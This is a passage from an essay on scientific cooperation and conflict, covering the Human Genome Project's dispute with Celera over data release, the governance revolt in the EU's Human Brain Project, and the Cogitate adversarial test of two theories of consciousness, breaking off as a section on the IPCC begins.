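Publicly funded laboratories and Celera had earlier sequenced the fruit fly genome in partnership, according to Sulston's (2006) book review *All for All*. Celera put the fly data in the public databases under some pressure, but human genes were worth far more to drug companies.

By late 1999 the public project's leaders thought Celera's methods were effective enough to consider cooperating. On 29 December negotiators met at Dulles airport, near Washington. The public side offered to merge the data and give Celera exclusive commercial rights for six to twelve months. The Los Angeles Times' *Rush to Crack Genetic Code Breeds Trouble* reports that Celera wanted five years of rights, including rights to any improvements public scientists made later. It also asked to distribute the data through its own website and to control some commercial uses, such as chips for testing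 thousands of genes at once.

Celera was spending hundreds of millions of dollars and did not want to give the results to its competitors, a concern that AI companies share. The public negotiators had moved far from the Bermuda Principles by offering any exclusive access, but five years of exclusivity would have covered much of the period when the data were most valuable.

On 28 February 2000 the public side sent Venter a letter setting out the disagreement and gave him about a week to reply, according to California Healthline's *Human Gene Map*. The Wellcome Trust then gave the letter to the press. Tony White, who ran Celera's parent company, called this "slimy" and said he no longer wanted to talk. Martinson (2000) reported that Venter called it "a low-life thing to do". White did not dispute the letter's account of what Celera had asked for. Releasing the letter made the public side's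 case well but ended what was probably already a small chance of a merger.

### A joint announcement and separate papers

Patrinos, the Energy Department official who had doubted nightly release, later negotiated a truce. He met Francis Collins and Venter over beer and pizza, and they agreed to announce their drafts together. Collins and Venter did so on 26 June 2000 at the White House with President Clinton, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, joined by video.

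Neither side had finished, and Sulston admits that both had to change their definitions to call their drafts complete. The public project had nearly failed to assemble its draft. Haussler, whose group at Santa Cruz was supposed to look for genes, told Gitschier in *Life, the Universe, and Everything* that two attempts to assemble the sequence were not succeeding. Jim Kent, a graduate student, then wrote a new program in about a month, and it first ran successfully four days before the announcement.

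The truce included a promise to publish at the same time, and most people expected both papers to appear in *Science*. The journal normally required authors to put sequences in a public database, where anyone could download, analyse and redistribute them. Celera wanted to keep its data on its own website. Companies had to pay, while academic users could download a million letters a week. At that rate, copying Celera's 2.91 billion letters would take 56 years. Academics could download more if a senior member of their institution signed a promise not to redistribute the data.

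The editors of *Science* argued that a company had a right to protect its investment and that Celera's website counted as a public database. Another argument for the arrangement is that Celera could otherwise have published nothing. But biologists need to search a whole genome at once and combine it with other data, and the ban on redistribution prevented that. If every company followed Celera's example, scientists would have to search each company's collection separately.

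The public scientists disagreed about how to respond. Sulston's colleagues wanted to move their paper to *Nature* immediately. The Americans preferred to wait for the exact terms because they did not want to appear hostile to American industry. When the terms arrived, the whole consortium agreed that they were unacceptable and submitted its paper to *Nature* on 7 December. The two papers came out a day apart in February 2001. Weitzman (2001) reported that the public draft covered 94% of the genome.

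Celera never released its data every three months. The economist Heidi Williams later compared genes the public project released first with genes available only from Celera. Maxson Jones and colleagues report that the public genes had 20–30% more scientific citations, and that researchers developed more diagnostic tests from them. This suggests that open release helped industry as well as science, although the two groups of genes may have differed in other ways.

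### How much of Celera's genome was Celera's?

*On the Sequencing of the Human Genome* (Waterston, Lander and Sulston, March 2002) questioned whether Celera's paper had shown that the whole-genome shotgun method worked. Celera had planned to read the genome about ten times over but stopped at just over five and added the public data. If reads fall at random, the share of letters they miss is about e⁻ᶜ, where c is the average number of times they cover each letter. Tenfold coverage would miss about 145,000 of the 3.2 billion letters, while fivefold coverage would miss about 22 million.

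Celera had used a computer to cut the public sequence into "faux reads", pieces the size of ordinary reads, which added another 2.9-fold coverage. Random reads at that level would miss about 5.5% of the genome, but the faux reads were evenly spaced and overlapped, so they missed nothing in the public sequence. Waterston and his co-authors argued that the faux reads also kept the information needed to reassemble that sequence.

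Gene Myers, who led the work on Celera's assembly program, replied with Venter and other colleagues in the journal's next issue. They argued that the public data had contributed little to the assembly. By Sulston's account, they concentrated on the first step, and he accepts that their program lost some of the information in the faux reads at that step. The GATTA example partly supports them, because if a computer cuts the correct sequence into four-letter pieces, those pieces fit the wrong order as well as the right one.

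Celera's later steps are harder to defend. It filled gaps with assembled public sequence and used public information to place its fragments on the chromosomes, and Sulston says nobody disputed this. It also produced a second assembly that openly relied on the public map, and used that assembly for most of the analysis in its paper. Phil Green, who had stayed out of the public project although it used his software, sided with Waterston and his co-authors in a published commentary.

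Celera's published genome therefore depended heavily on public data. This left open whether the shotgun method could have worked alone, because Celera had not published an assembly made only from its own reads. A public-private consortium soon combined the two approaches to sequence the mouse genome, using shotgun reads for speed and mapped pieces for the parts that were hard to finish. Nobody had a complete human genome until *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) filled the remaining gaps. Myers was a co-author, as was Richard Durbin, who had criticised Celera's assembly on behalf of the Sanger Centre in 2001.

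### Fort Lauderdale

Celera's use of the public data increased an old worry that anyone could take a sequence from a public database and publish an analysis before the people who had produced it did. The NHGRI's restriction of December 2000 was meant to prevent this, but by 2002 scientists were arguing about whether public data should carry any restrictions.

In January 2003 the Wellcome Trust brought about 40 people, including sequencers, data users and journal editors, to Fort Lauderdale, Florida. Their agreement, set out in Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003), extended rapid release to all sequence data and to other "community resource projects", which exist mainly to produce data for everyone. They agreed that funders should require free release and also pay the producers to analyse their own data. Producers should publish a description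 of each project at the start, listing their planned analyses, so that others could cite it and know which analyses to leave to the producers. Users should respect the producers' "legitimate interest" in publishing the first full account.

This agreement said there should be no restrictions on using the data, and that producers had to accept occasional bad manners by users as a "necessary risk". It did not give producers the right to publish the first global analysis, though people often say it did. The next month, the NHGRI proposed new rules that dropped its formal restriction and relied instead on etiquette, journal referees and grant reviewers.

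Relying on etiquette kept the data open but left its users unsure what they could publish. Berkeley Lab's *Updating the Genome Data Sharing Agreement* (2019) describes years of debate over whether data producers had an unspoken right to publish first. Sixteen years after the meeting, 50 co-authors were still trying to settle the question in *Toward Unrestricted Use of Public Genomic Data* (2019).

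## The Human Brain Project: a revolt over research priorities

Funding agencies set the terms in the Human Genome Project, but in the Human Brain Project a few participating scientists controlled how the project divided its grants, some of which went to their own research. When these scientists dropped a branch of neuroscience from the plan in 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists threatened a boycott.

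### What the European Union agreed to fund

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate a small piece of rat brain, with about 100,000 neurons, on an IBM supercomputer. In a 2009 talk he promised that within ten years he would simulate the human brain's 86 billion neurons and the 100 trillion synapses connecting them. This would require simulating about 860,000 times as many neurons as in the piece of rat brain.

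The European Commission was then planning a competition for "flagship" projects worth at least €1 billion each. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* describes the competition as partly industrial policy, driven by fear of falling further behind the United States in computing. In January 2013, a 25-member jury chose two winners from six finalists: Markram's project and one on graphene, a very thin form of carbon. The Commission never named the jurors, saying it wanted to protect them from repercussions. At least one was a neuroscientist, but the others came from different fields.

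Frégnac and Laurent (2014) explained in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* that the Commission would pay only about half of the €1 billion, for a core project. The rest depended on "partnering projects", for which scientists would raise money from national agencies and other sources. The Human Brain Project's managers would then decide which partnering projects to accept.

EPFL coordinated the project, which began in October 2013. Markram, his EPFL colleague Richard Frackowiak and the Heidelberg physicist Karlheinz Meier made up its executive committee. Mediators later found that Markram and two other scientists controlled the board of directors, and through it the distribution of funds among 112 institutions. Some of this money went to projects led by Markram and several other board members. Markram also belonged to all the advisory boards that were supposed to give him independent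 advice.

A laboratory that opposed the Human Brain Project's leaders was arguing with the people who decided its grant. Large physics experiments such as ATLAS rarely face this problem in the same form, because their member institutes provide their own funding.

### The cut and the open letter

The project lost some likely supporters before it began. Frégnac (2023) recalls in *Flagship Afterthoughts* that theorists clashed with Markram over the plan in 2011, and that Germany's Bernstein centres and London's Gatsby unit, both leaders in theoretical neuroscience, pulled out.

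Planning for the second phase, due to start in 2016, began in January 2014, only three months after the launch. At the end of May the executive committee decided to cut several parts of the project, including cognitive neuroscience. This field studies how the brain produces things like memory, emotion and decisions, and its researchers later ran joint experiments on rival theories of consciousness. Stanislas Dehaene, who led the cognitive neuroscience work, withdrew on 30 May. Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan* quotes him complaining of "gobbledegook and absence of transparent democratic reviewing". The cut removed 18 laboratories.

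On 7 July, 154 scientists sent the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They said the project was "not on course" and asked the Commission to examine its science and management before renewing it. They wanted an open review by named reviewers, some of whom would then join an outside steering committee to ensure the project followed the review's recommendations. If the Commission could not arrange this, they wanted it to give the money to individual researchers instead, for example through the European Research Council. The signatories pledged not to apply for partnering projects until the Commission met their demands.

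Dehaene did not sign, but more than 800 people eventually did, including Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that October. Some signatories had never belonged to the project and would have had no vote in it under any rules. They could still seriously damage it, because the partnering projects were supposed to supply about half the budget and much of the data.

### Was the simulation premature?

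Markram wanted to simulate the brain from the bottom up. Researchers would measure the properties of individual neurons and their connections, express them as equations, and run the equations together on a supercomputer. If the details were right, the simulated cells should behave like brain tissue, and researchers could then use them to study diseases or test drugs.

Frégnac and Laurent objected that nobody had the data a simulation would need. A simulation has to specify which neurons connect to which, and no detailed map of those connections existed. Laboratories also recorded their measurements under different conditions and had no common format for combining them. Modellers have to choose values for anything that hasn't been measured, and a model with enough adjustable values can match existing data even if it is wrong.

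The critics considered the lack of hypotheses an even bigger problem. A simulation can test an idea about the brain only if someone has stated the idea and said what result would refute it. Cognitive neuroscientists could have helped with this, since they study what a working brain does and so what a simulation should reproduce. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, the mediators agreed that leaving these researchers out weakened the project's plan to validate its simulations.

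### Who could overrule the committee?

The complaint about governance would have been just as serious if the simulation had been a good idea. People who distribute shared money should not decide on their own grants, and members who disagree need someone else to appeal to. Frégnac and Laurent doubted that all the partners had seen the 180-page draft agreement for the next phase. By comparison, IceCube gives every member two weeks to comment on a paper.

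The graphene flagship had the same funder, budget and starting date as the Human Brain Project, but all its subproject leaders sat on its executive board, and it caused little controversy. The comparison supports the critics, although graphene researchers also had an easier task. They were developing uses for a known material, while the brain researchers had to agree on how the brain works.

The two complaints reinforced each other because the committee's members favoured simulation and computing and also controlled the budget. Neuroscientists who lost the scientific argument could reasonably suspect that they never got a fair hearing.

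### The case for the project

Markram told Nature that his critics were a minority of the participants and that accusations of secrecy were "entirely groundless". He told BBC News that "some fight the inevitable change" (*Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project*). Supporters pointed out that biologists had also attacked the Human Genome Project at first. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technical obstacles. Nobody could say what would count as a finished simulation of the brain.

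Frackowiak called the project "a CERN for the brain". The comparison hurt his case because physicists at CERN share instruments that collect new data, and the large experiments there elect their own leaders.

A better defence is that the Commission had paid for a computing project. The money came from its technology programme, and Nature described the original purpose as promoting digital technologies by supporting and learning from neuroscience. Frégnac, a critic, acknowledges that negotiations with the Commission after the competition had already moved the plan towards databases and supercomputers. Meier said that people on the computing side were content, and suggested that biologists were less used to projects of this size than physicists were. Many of the critics also had an interest in the outcome, because they could have competed for the individual grants they proposed as an alternative.

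These arguments partly justify the committee's priorities, but they do not justify giving its members so much influence over their own funding, and the project soon made concessions on this point. In its official reply, quoted in New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, the project said it was "saddened" by the letter but recognised "important concerns". Markram accepted a proposal from the advisory boards for an elected chair who did not lead a subproject, and for an elected executive committee with terms of up to three years. Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon who had helped organise the letter, thought this was not enough, because the project would still not represent neuroscientists in general.

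### The mediation

In September 2014 Philippe Gillet of EPFL became president of the project's board of directors. That autumn the board asked Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, to mediate. He worked with a committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project, whose task was to propose a new governance system and a more balanced scientific programme.

Marquardt's institution, Jülich, ran one of the project's supercomputers, so he was not a complete outsider. His committee included Peter Dayan of University College London, one of the letter's original signatories. Including both participants and critics probably made the findings easier to accept. However, Jülich later took over the scientific leadership from EPFL. This does not show that Marquardt favoured his own institution, but a mediator from a centre with no stake in the project would have avoided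 the suspicion.

The mediators' report came out in March 2015, backed by all but two of the committee's members. Scientific American judged that it agreed with the critics on almost every point. The report criticized the project for raising "unrealistic expectations" and losing scientific credibility. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) lists the report's main scientific recommendations. The report recommended that the project pursue fewer goals, make them concrete and achievable in the time available, and bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience. It also recommended building several kinds of model covering different scales, spending part of the budget on open competitions, and describing the project's aims honestly to the public.

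The board had started to act before the report appeared. Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that the board voted on 26 February to disband the three-person executive committee. A 22-member board replaced the committee. In March the directors voted to restore cognitive neuroscience and set up a working group on governance that drew on the heads of organisations such as CERN and the European Space Agency. According to slides that the Human Brain Project (2015) showed its funders that September, an open competition had already selected four projects in systems and cognitive neuroscience, worth €8 million in total, or about 9% of the €89 million planned for the next two years. Every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for funding every two years.

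Marquardt's committee could only make recommendations, but the board had strong reasons to follow them. The next grant was due to start in April 2016, and the boycott threatened the partnering money. The Commission's reviewers had also called for changes to decision-making and to how groups worked together, as Grant reported in *Human Brain Project Reviewed*. Without that pressure, the leaders might have stopped at the modest changes they had accepted in July 2014.

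The Commission deserves some of the blame for the crisis. It set up the project without the usual checks on conflicts of interest, and mentioned governance problems only after the open letter. American neuroscientists had similar worries about the BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama announced in April 2013. The US National Institute of Mental Health put that programme on hold, appointed 15 experts and spent a year letting scientists define it in public workshops. Researchers then competed for grants through ordinary peer review. A year's delay at the start would have harmed the Human Brain Project much less than a public revolt in its first year.

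### What the money bought

The project ended in September 2023, having received far less money than the Commission had announced. The planned figures below come from its 2015 slides, and the actual totals come from Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

| Source of money | Planned | Received |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €500 million | €406 million |
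| Partners and other sources | €500 million | about €201 million |
| Total | €1,000 million | €607 million |

Most of the shortfall came from the half that depended on partners. The boycott may have contributed, but national agencies had other reasons to hold back, and the mediators had already found them reluctant to take part.

More than 500 researchers at 155 institutions produced over 3,000 publications. They made a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain areas and opened two types of brain-inspired computer to outside users. One team built personalised brain models to help surgeons find where a patient's epileptic seizures begin, and recruited 356 people in France for a clinical trial. The data and software are now part of EBRAINS, an online platform that had about 8,500 returning users when the project closed.

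The project did not simulate a human brain. One detailed map of a part of the hippocampus that is important for memory contains about 5 million neurons, or one in every 17,000 in the brain. Frégnac writes that most participants never expected a full simulation within ten years. He also quotes the project's closing position paper, which describes a full replica as "neither achievable nor does it seem of clear practical use". By then, the project agreed with its critics on the main scientific question of 2014.

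Evaluators disagree about whether the results justified the cost. Pipa and colleagues, an expert panel appointed by the Commission, credit the project with a "transformative impact" on several fields and report that it exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets. The project set those targets itself, and several measured how many people used EBRAINS. Frégnac, who took part in the first phase, calls the results disappointing for the money. He also argues that nobody can judge the project consistently from start to finish, because its goals kept changing and the Commission often replaced its reviewers. Fred Wolf, a theorist who left after signing the letter, expected at least one conceptual breakthrough in ten years and saw none.

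The panel argues convincingly that the project produced useful tools, but does not compare them with what the same money could have achieved as individual grants, the alternative the signatories had proposed.

### A different project under the same name

The reform kept the consortium going for another eight years but did not prevent the kind of fragmentation that CDF avoided. Laboratories had left, the original leaders had lost their posts, and partners contributed less than half of what the plan required. Senior leaders also continued to disagree. Christoph Ebell, the executive director who had overseen the reforms, resigned in 2018 over "differences of opinion on governance and on strategic orientations" (quoted in BioCentury's *Management tracks*, 2018). EPFL stopped coordinating the project in 2021, and Markram did not attend the closing events.

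The science changed too. Members of the project's ethics team wrote in *Beyond Research Ethics* that the early emphasis on bottom-up simulation had "given way" to building computing infrastructure for neuroscience. Researchers turned to brain imaging and to models that treat large groups of neurons as single units. These models need much less data and computing power than simulations of every cell.

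Some of the original work survived. A participant's article, *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, traces one part of the project to a group of European laboratories that had been designing brain-inspired computers before the flagship began, and says that their research continued "almost intact". Meier had belonged to that group. The reform therefore saved the institution and its computing work but replaced Markram's central idea, largely as the mediators had recommended.

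Oddly, the project's main legacy is EBRAINS, a platform for data and software, although Frégnac and Laurent had complained in 2014 that the project was becoming "an expensive database-management project". The later project, however, offered the platform as a service to other neuroscientists, which critics such as Dayan and Mainen had supported all along. Many neuroscientists remained wary, and in 2024 Pipa and colleagues still found the field partly polarised by the early conflict. In March 2023 the Commission rejected a €38 million application to keep EBRAINS running. It reopened the competition that June and then awarded the same amount for work until 2026.

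## Testing two theories of consciousness: rivals who agreed on the experiment in advance

In 2018, four years after he withdrew from the Human Brain Project, Stanislas Dehaene joined a plan to test his theory of consciousness against its main rival. He and Giulio Tononi of the University of Wisconsin, who proposed the rival theory, agreed beforehand which results would count against each theory, and left others to run the experiment. Researchers call this an adversarial collaboration, in which people who expect opposite results design a study together.

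### Kahneman's case for working with opponents

In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended the method as a substitute for "angry science". He meant the usual round of critique, reply and rejoinder, in which critics attack the weakest argument they can find and hardly anyone concedes a point.

Kahneman first tried this with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about 40 years earlier. They had discovered an effect in visual perception but disagreed about the role of attention in it. Kahneman would design an experiment, and Treisman would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When the experiment produced that result, she would explain within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she designed a test of his view and he lost. He called this sudden ingenuity the "15 IQ point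 benefit".

Kahneman thought that theorists who accept a test and then revise their theory to fit the result do so in good faith. Before the experiment, they reason forward from the theory and see no way around its prediction, so they accept the test. Once they have the result, they can much more easily work backwards to a small change in the theory that would have produced it.

In a later dispute, Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig chose an arbiter they both trusted, Barbara Mellers. The protocol they published has the arbiter keep records, since the parties will later argue about what they predicted. Both sides must accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose a further experiment.

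Kahneman did not expect any of this to change the opponents' minds. All three of his own experimental collaborations produced messy results, with wrong predictions on both sides. He came to see such results as useful, because theorists working alone tend to choose experiments that will favour their theories, while an opponent looks for experiments those theories will fail. Other scientists can then judge which theory the results count against, even if its author can't.

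By the time of the lecture, the Templeton Foundation was spending $20 million on five adversarial collaborations about consciousness. The theorists had to promise to take unwelcome results seriously, but Kahneman predicted that they would "go back on this commitment."

### What the two theories claim

According to Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory, the brain processes much information unconsciously and in parallel. A piece of information becomes conscious when a network of connected areas suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it across the brain. Dehaene and his colleagues call this amplification "ignition". The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is a central part of the network.

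Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) starts from features that every experience has, such as unity and specific contents. Tononi asks what a physical system must be like to have such experiences, and concludes that its parts must affect one another in a way that can't be reduced to the workings of separate pieces. A quantity called phi measures how far a system meets this condition. On this view, consciousness doesn't require broadcasting. IIT's proponents expect consciousness to reside mainly at the back of the brain, because the dense, grid-like wiring there should produce a high phi.

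Both central ideas are difficult to test directly, but the two sides had made conflicting claims about where and when the brain activity behind consciousness should occur.

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can a computer read what a person is seeing? | In the prefrontal cortex as well as further back | Best at the back, and prefrontal data should add nothing |
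| What happens while a picture stays in view? | A prefrontal burst when it appears and another when it disappears, with little in between | Activity at the back of the brain for as long as the person sees it |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas specialised for faces or objects with the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The same specialised areas with early visual areas, throughout |

### Agreeing on the experiment

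Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts led the project, which became the Cogitate Consortium. None of them was committed to either theory. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes how a group met at the Allen Institute in early 2018 to list where the theories conflicted. The three leaders then spent months working out experiments with the theorists. They preregistered the predictions and what each outcome would mean, amended the plan after pilot tests, and froze it before collecting data. Some failed predictions would count as refutations, and others only as challenges because a weakness in the methods might explain the failure.

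In the main experiment, participants saw one picture at a time for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The pictures showed faces, objects, letters or meaningless letter-like shapes, from the front or either side. In one block a participant might look for a particular face and a particular object, so the letters were plainly visible but irrelevant to the task. In another block the letters were relevant instead of the faces. This let analysts separate the brain activity involved in seeing something from the activity involved in doing a task with it.

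Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the consortium's paper in *Nature*, used three recording methods on 256 people:

- 120 people had functional MRI scans, which track blood flow. They show where activity occurs but are too slow to time it precisely.
- 102 people had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. It times activity precisely but can confuse signals from different areas.
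- 34 epilepsy patients already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. Electrodes are precise in both respects, but only cover the places where surgeons put them.

Two or three laboratories collected the data for each method, and the theories' proponents took no part in collecting or analyzing them. One group of patients was at the University of Wisconsin, Tononi's university, so they had to be kept separate from the data within one institution as well as between institutions.

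The consortium also held back data from two thirds of the MRI and MEG participants. Analysts used the other third to choose their methods, added those methods to the preregistration, and then applied them to the held-back data. The original plan was to split the data in half. They did not hold back any electrode data, because electrode patients are rare and the pandemic had made recruitment harder. This gap mattered because the electrodes provided the clearest evidence about timing.

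### Where each theory failed

A theory passed the first test if analysts could read both a picture's category and its orientation from the brain areas the theory considered important. Software told faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using electrodes at the back of the brain and about 70% using prefrontal electrodes, compared with 50% for guessing. Both theories therefore passed on category. Orientation was also easy to read at the back. Electrodes and MRI showed no sign of it in the prefrontal cortex. Decoding from MEG data was 35% accurate there, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and the signal may have leaked from areas further back.

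IIT passed this test, although the two sides had agreed beforehand that it was not critical for IIT. As IIT's proponents had predicted, adding prefrontal data did not make the software more accurate. That result does not count against the workspace theory, because in that theory the prefrontal cortex passes information on without adding to it.

The second test concerned brain activity while a picture stays in view. IIT passed again, though only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture did. Information about a picture's category also lasted, but information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, even though the face was still on the screen.

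The workspace theory failed the second test. It predicted two bursts of prefrontal activity, one when a picture appeared and one when it disappeared. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 recorded a response to the pictures, but none recorded both bursts. The analysis could detect this pattern, since it found it at ten electrodes in visual areas. A looser search found one prefrontal electrode with both bursts, but they came earlier than predicted. Participants had obviously noticed the picture disappear, and the theory does not explain how they became conscious of the change if the workspace did not ignite.

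IIT did worst on the third test. Its proponents had predicted that areas specialised for faces or objects would stay synchronised with early visual areas at high frequencies. The analysts found only brief synchrony at low frequencies, most of it due to the brain's general response to a new picture. The electrodes also did not show the synchrony that the workspace theory predicted. A different measure found brief links to the prefrontal cortex at about the time the theory predicted, but the consortium had not preregistered this analysis and called it exploratory. The test of IIT's prediction was also weaker, because only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

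The first results came out in 2023. *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, a commentary on them, concluded that IIT had not won but that its rival had done worse. This is a fair count of passes and failures, but IIT had less at stake in the first test. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

### How the theorists responded

Kahneman's forecast was largely correct. IIT's proponents emphasised the two tests their theory had passed. They suggested that the missing synchrony was due to the shortage of electrodes in early visual areas, or that it might occur at lower frequencies. The first explanation is reasonable, and they could test it by recording from more places. The second doesn't fit the data very well, because the low-frequency synchrony ended within 0.75 seconds, while some pictures stayed on the screen for twice as long. IIT's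 proponents also complained that analysts had relaxed the agreed rule for choosing electrodes. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge the change but report that the stricter rule gave similar results.

Defenders of the workspace theory replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*. They pointed out that, as their theory had predicted, clearly visible pictures caused ignition in the prefrontal cortex even when irrelevant to the task. They also objected that the experiment could not test the theory's central claim, about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because participants consciously saw every picture.

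Dehaene had helped to design the experiment, and the protocol he co-signed described one of its predictions about clearly visible pictures as the most critical for his theory. The objection is still partly fair, because the *Nature* paper covered only the first of the consortium's two planned experiments. The second was designed to compare seen and unseen pictures by keeping participants too busy to notice some of them. The New York Times (2025) describes a video game in which participants caught coloured disks and pressed a button if they saw a blurry face drift past.

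One passage of the protocol also said that the workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when a picture disappeared, but another said only that this would "possibly" happen. The final preregistration resolved the inconsistency by stating that the absence of either burst would challenge the theory. Without that clarification, Dehaene's side could have said that it had never made a firm prediction.

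One participant did publicly concede a bet, though not his theory. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who became a leading supporter of IIT, bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would identify the brain activity responsible for consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023, and Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* reports that the Cogitate results supported the concession. Both men are among the *Nature* paper's co-authors. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a theory of his own, told The New York Times that he did not think the results had "done anything to the theories". Anil Seth of the University of Sussex was more positive, but thought the most anyone could hope for was that "other people may change their minds".

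### The pseudoscience letter

Melloni presented the results in New York in June 2023, and the consortium submitted its paper to *Nature*. Lau, one of the referees, advised that the project did not test the theories meaningfully, partly because it had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. He posted his review online in August. In September, he and others released an open letter with 124 signatories that called IIT pseudoscience.

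The letter's signatories argued that if any system that integrates information is conscious, even plants might be slightly conscious, and they considered such claims untestable. They also argued that the experiment had not tested the theory as a whole. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, they dismissed what it did test as "hand-picked auxiliary components" that many other theories shared or that scientists already knew to be true.

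Seth, who had criticised IIT himself, responded in Nautilus that researchers regularly listed it among the four main approaches to consciousness. In a survey at the field's main conference, nearly half of respondents had called it definitely or probably promising. This shows that the signatories did not speak for the whole field, though a popular theory can still be untestable.

The two sides resumed the argument in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025), co-written by many of the other critics, argued that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact". *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025) examined the accusation and looked for lessons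 the field could draw from the quarrel.

The critics were right that the experiment did not test phi and that several theories place consciousness at the back of the brain. Ferrante and colleagues accept the second point. But the prediction of sustained synchrony was more distinctive to IIT, and it failed, so scientists can hardly have known it to be true already. The objection that the experiment left a theory's core claims untested also applies to the workspace theory, which the letter did not call pseudoscience. The more specific argument of 2025, that nobody could ever test IIT's central claims, is serious, and recordings of brain activity in human volunteers are unlikely to answer it.

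The quarrel also exposed a limit of the agreement behind Cogitate. A 2021 survey counted 29 theories of consciousness, and the agreement bound only the originators of two. Supporters of the other 27 had not endorsed the experiment and had no reason to accept its rules, but a journal might ask some of them to referee the paper. The consortium could have invited some of them to criticise the design in 2018, when there was still time to change it.

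### Blaming an assumption

A theory makes predictions only in combination with other assumptions. To predict a recording from IIT, its proponents had to assume that consciousness resides at the back of the brain, that the relevant cells synchronise at high frequencies, and that a handful of electrodes would detect this synchrony. If the recording doesn't match the prediction, they can give up one of these assumptions and keep the theory. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that both sides could do this.

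Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a theory and one extra assumption together guarantee a certain result, and that the result is less likely, by the same amount, if either is wrong. If the result does not appear, the odds that the theory is true should be multiplied by the probability that the assumption was false. Take someone who is 80% confident in the theory, which is odds of 4 to 1:

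- If they were 90% sure of the assumption, the odds fall to 0.4 to 1 (4 × 0.1), and their confidence in the theory should drop to about 29%.
- If they were only 50% sure of it, the odds fall to 2 to 1 (4 × 0.5), and their confidence should drop only to about 67%.

The same failure can therefore do serious or minor damage to a theory, depending on how much someone trusted the assumption beforehand. Kahneman's 15 IQ points amount to lowering that trust after seeing the result. An obvious remedy is for each side to write down, along with its predictions, how much it trusts the assumptions. Cogitate did part of this by ranking the predictions by importance in advance, but Ferrante and colleagues say the field still urgently needs a formal method for combining results of different weight.

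Even without such a method, the experiment narrowed the dispute. Workspace theorists now have to explain how people notice that a picture has gone, and whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person sees or only broad categories such as "face". IIT's proponents have to find the synchrony or explain why it isn't necessary. Kahneman borrowed the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between theories that improve when they are revised to fit unexpected results and theories whose revisions only protect them from those results. A useful test is whether the revised theory makes a new prediction that could also fail. Attributing a failed prediction to a shortage of electrodes passes this test if somebody then records from more of them.

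Some of this work is under way. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. In animals, researchers can place electrodes where the theories require them and interfere with a brain area to see whether it is necessary for consciousness. This would be a more direct test, although animals cannot describe what they experience.

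Another Templeton collaboration, Intrepid, compares IIT with theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes one of its experiments, which uses the blind spot, a small gap in each eye's field of vision. IIT's proponents predict that differences in the brain's wiring should distort how people experience the space around the gap, even where there is no neural activity. The theorists register their predictions in advance, and the project will use a Bayesian analysis, a more elaborate version of the arithmetic above, to compare how well each theory predicted the results. Both of these 2026 papers are plans and contain no results.

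## The IPCC and the International AI Safety Report: writing one assessment for many governments

The organisers of the consciousness experiment asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves, but governments making climate policy wanted scientists to do it for them. Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for that purpose in 1988. Its authors assess published research, and it does none of its own. Each cycle of reports takes six or seven years. The IPCC's members are countries, so the governments that will have to act on the reports also help to produce them. Two newer assessments, both of AI, give governments much less influence over the text.

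### How the IPCC writes a report

Governments are most involved at the beginning and end of an assessment. They first decide whether to produce a report, then approve its outline. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on observations of IPCC plenary sessions from 2014 to 2022, describes delegates arguing over single terms in the outline. Some oil-producing countries have opposed the term "fossil fuel" to divert attention from the main causes of climate change.

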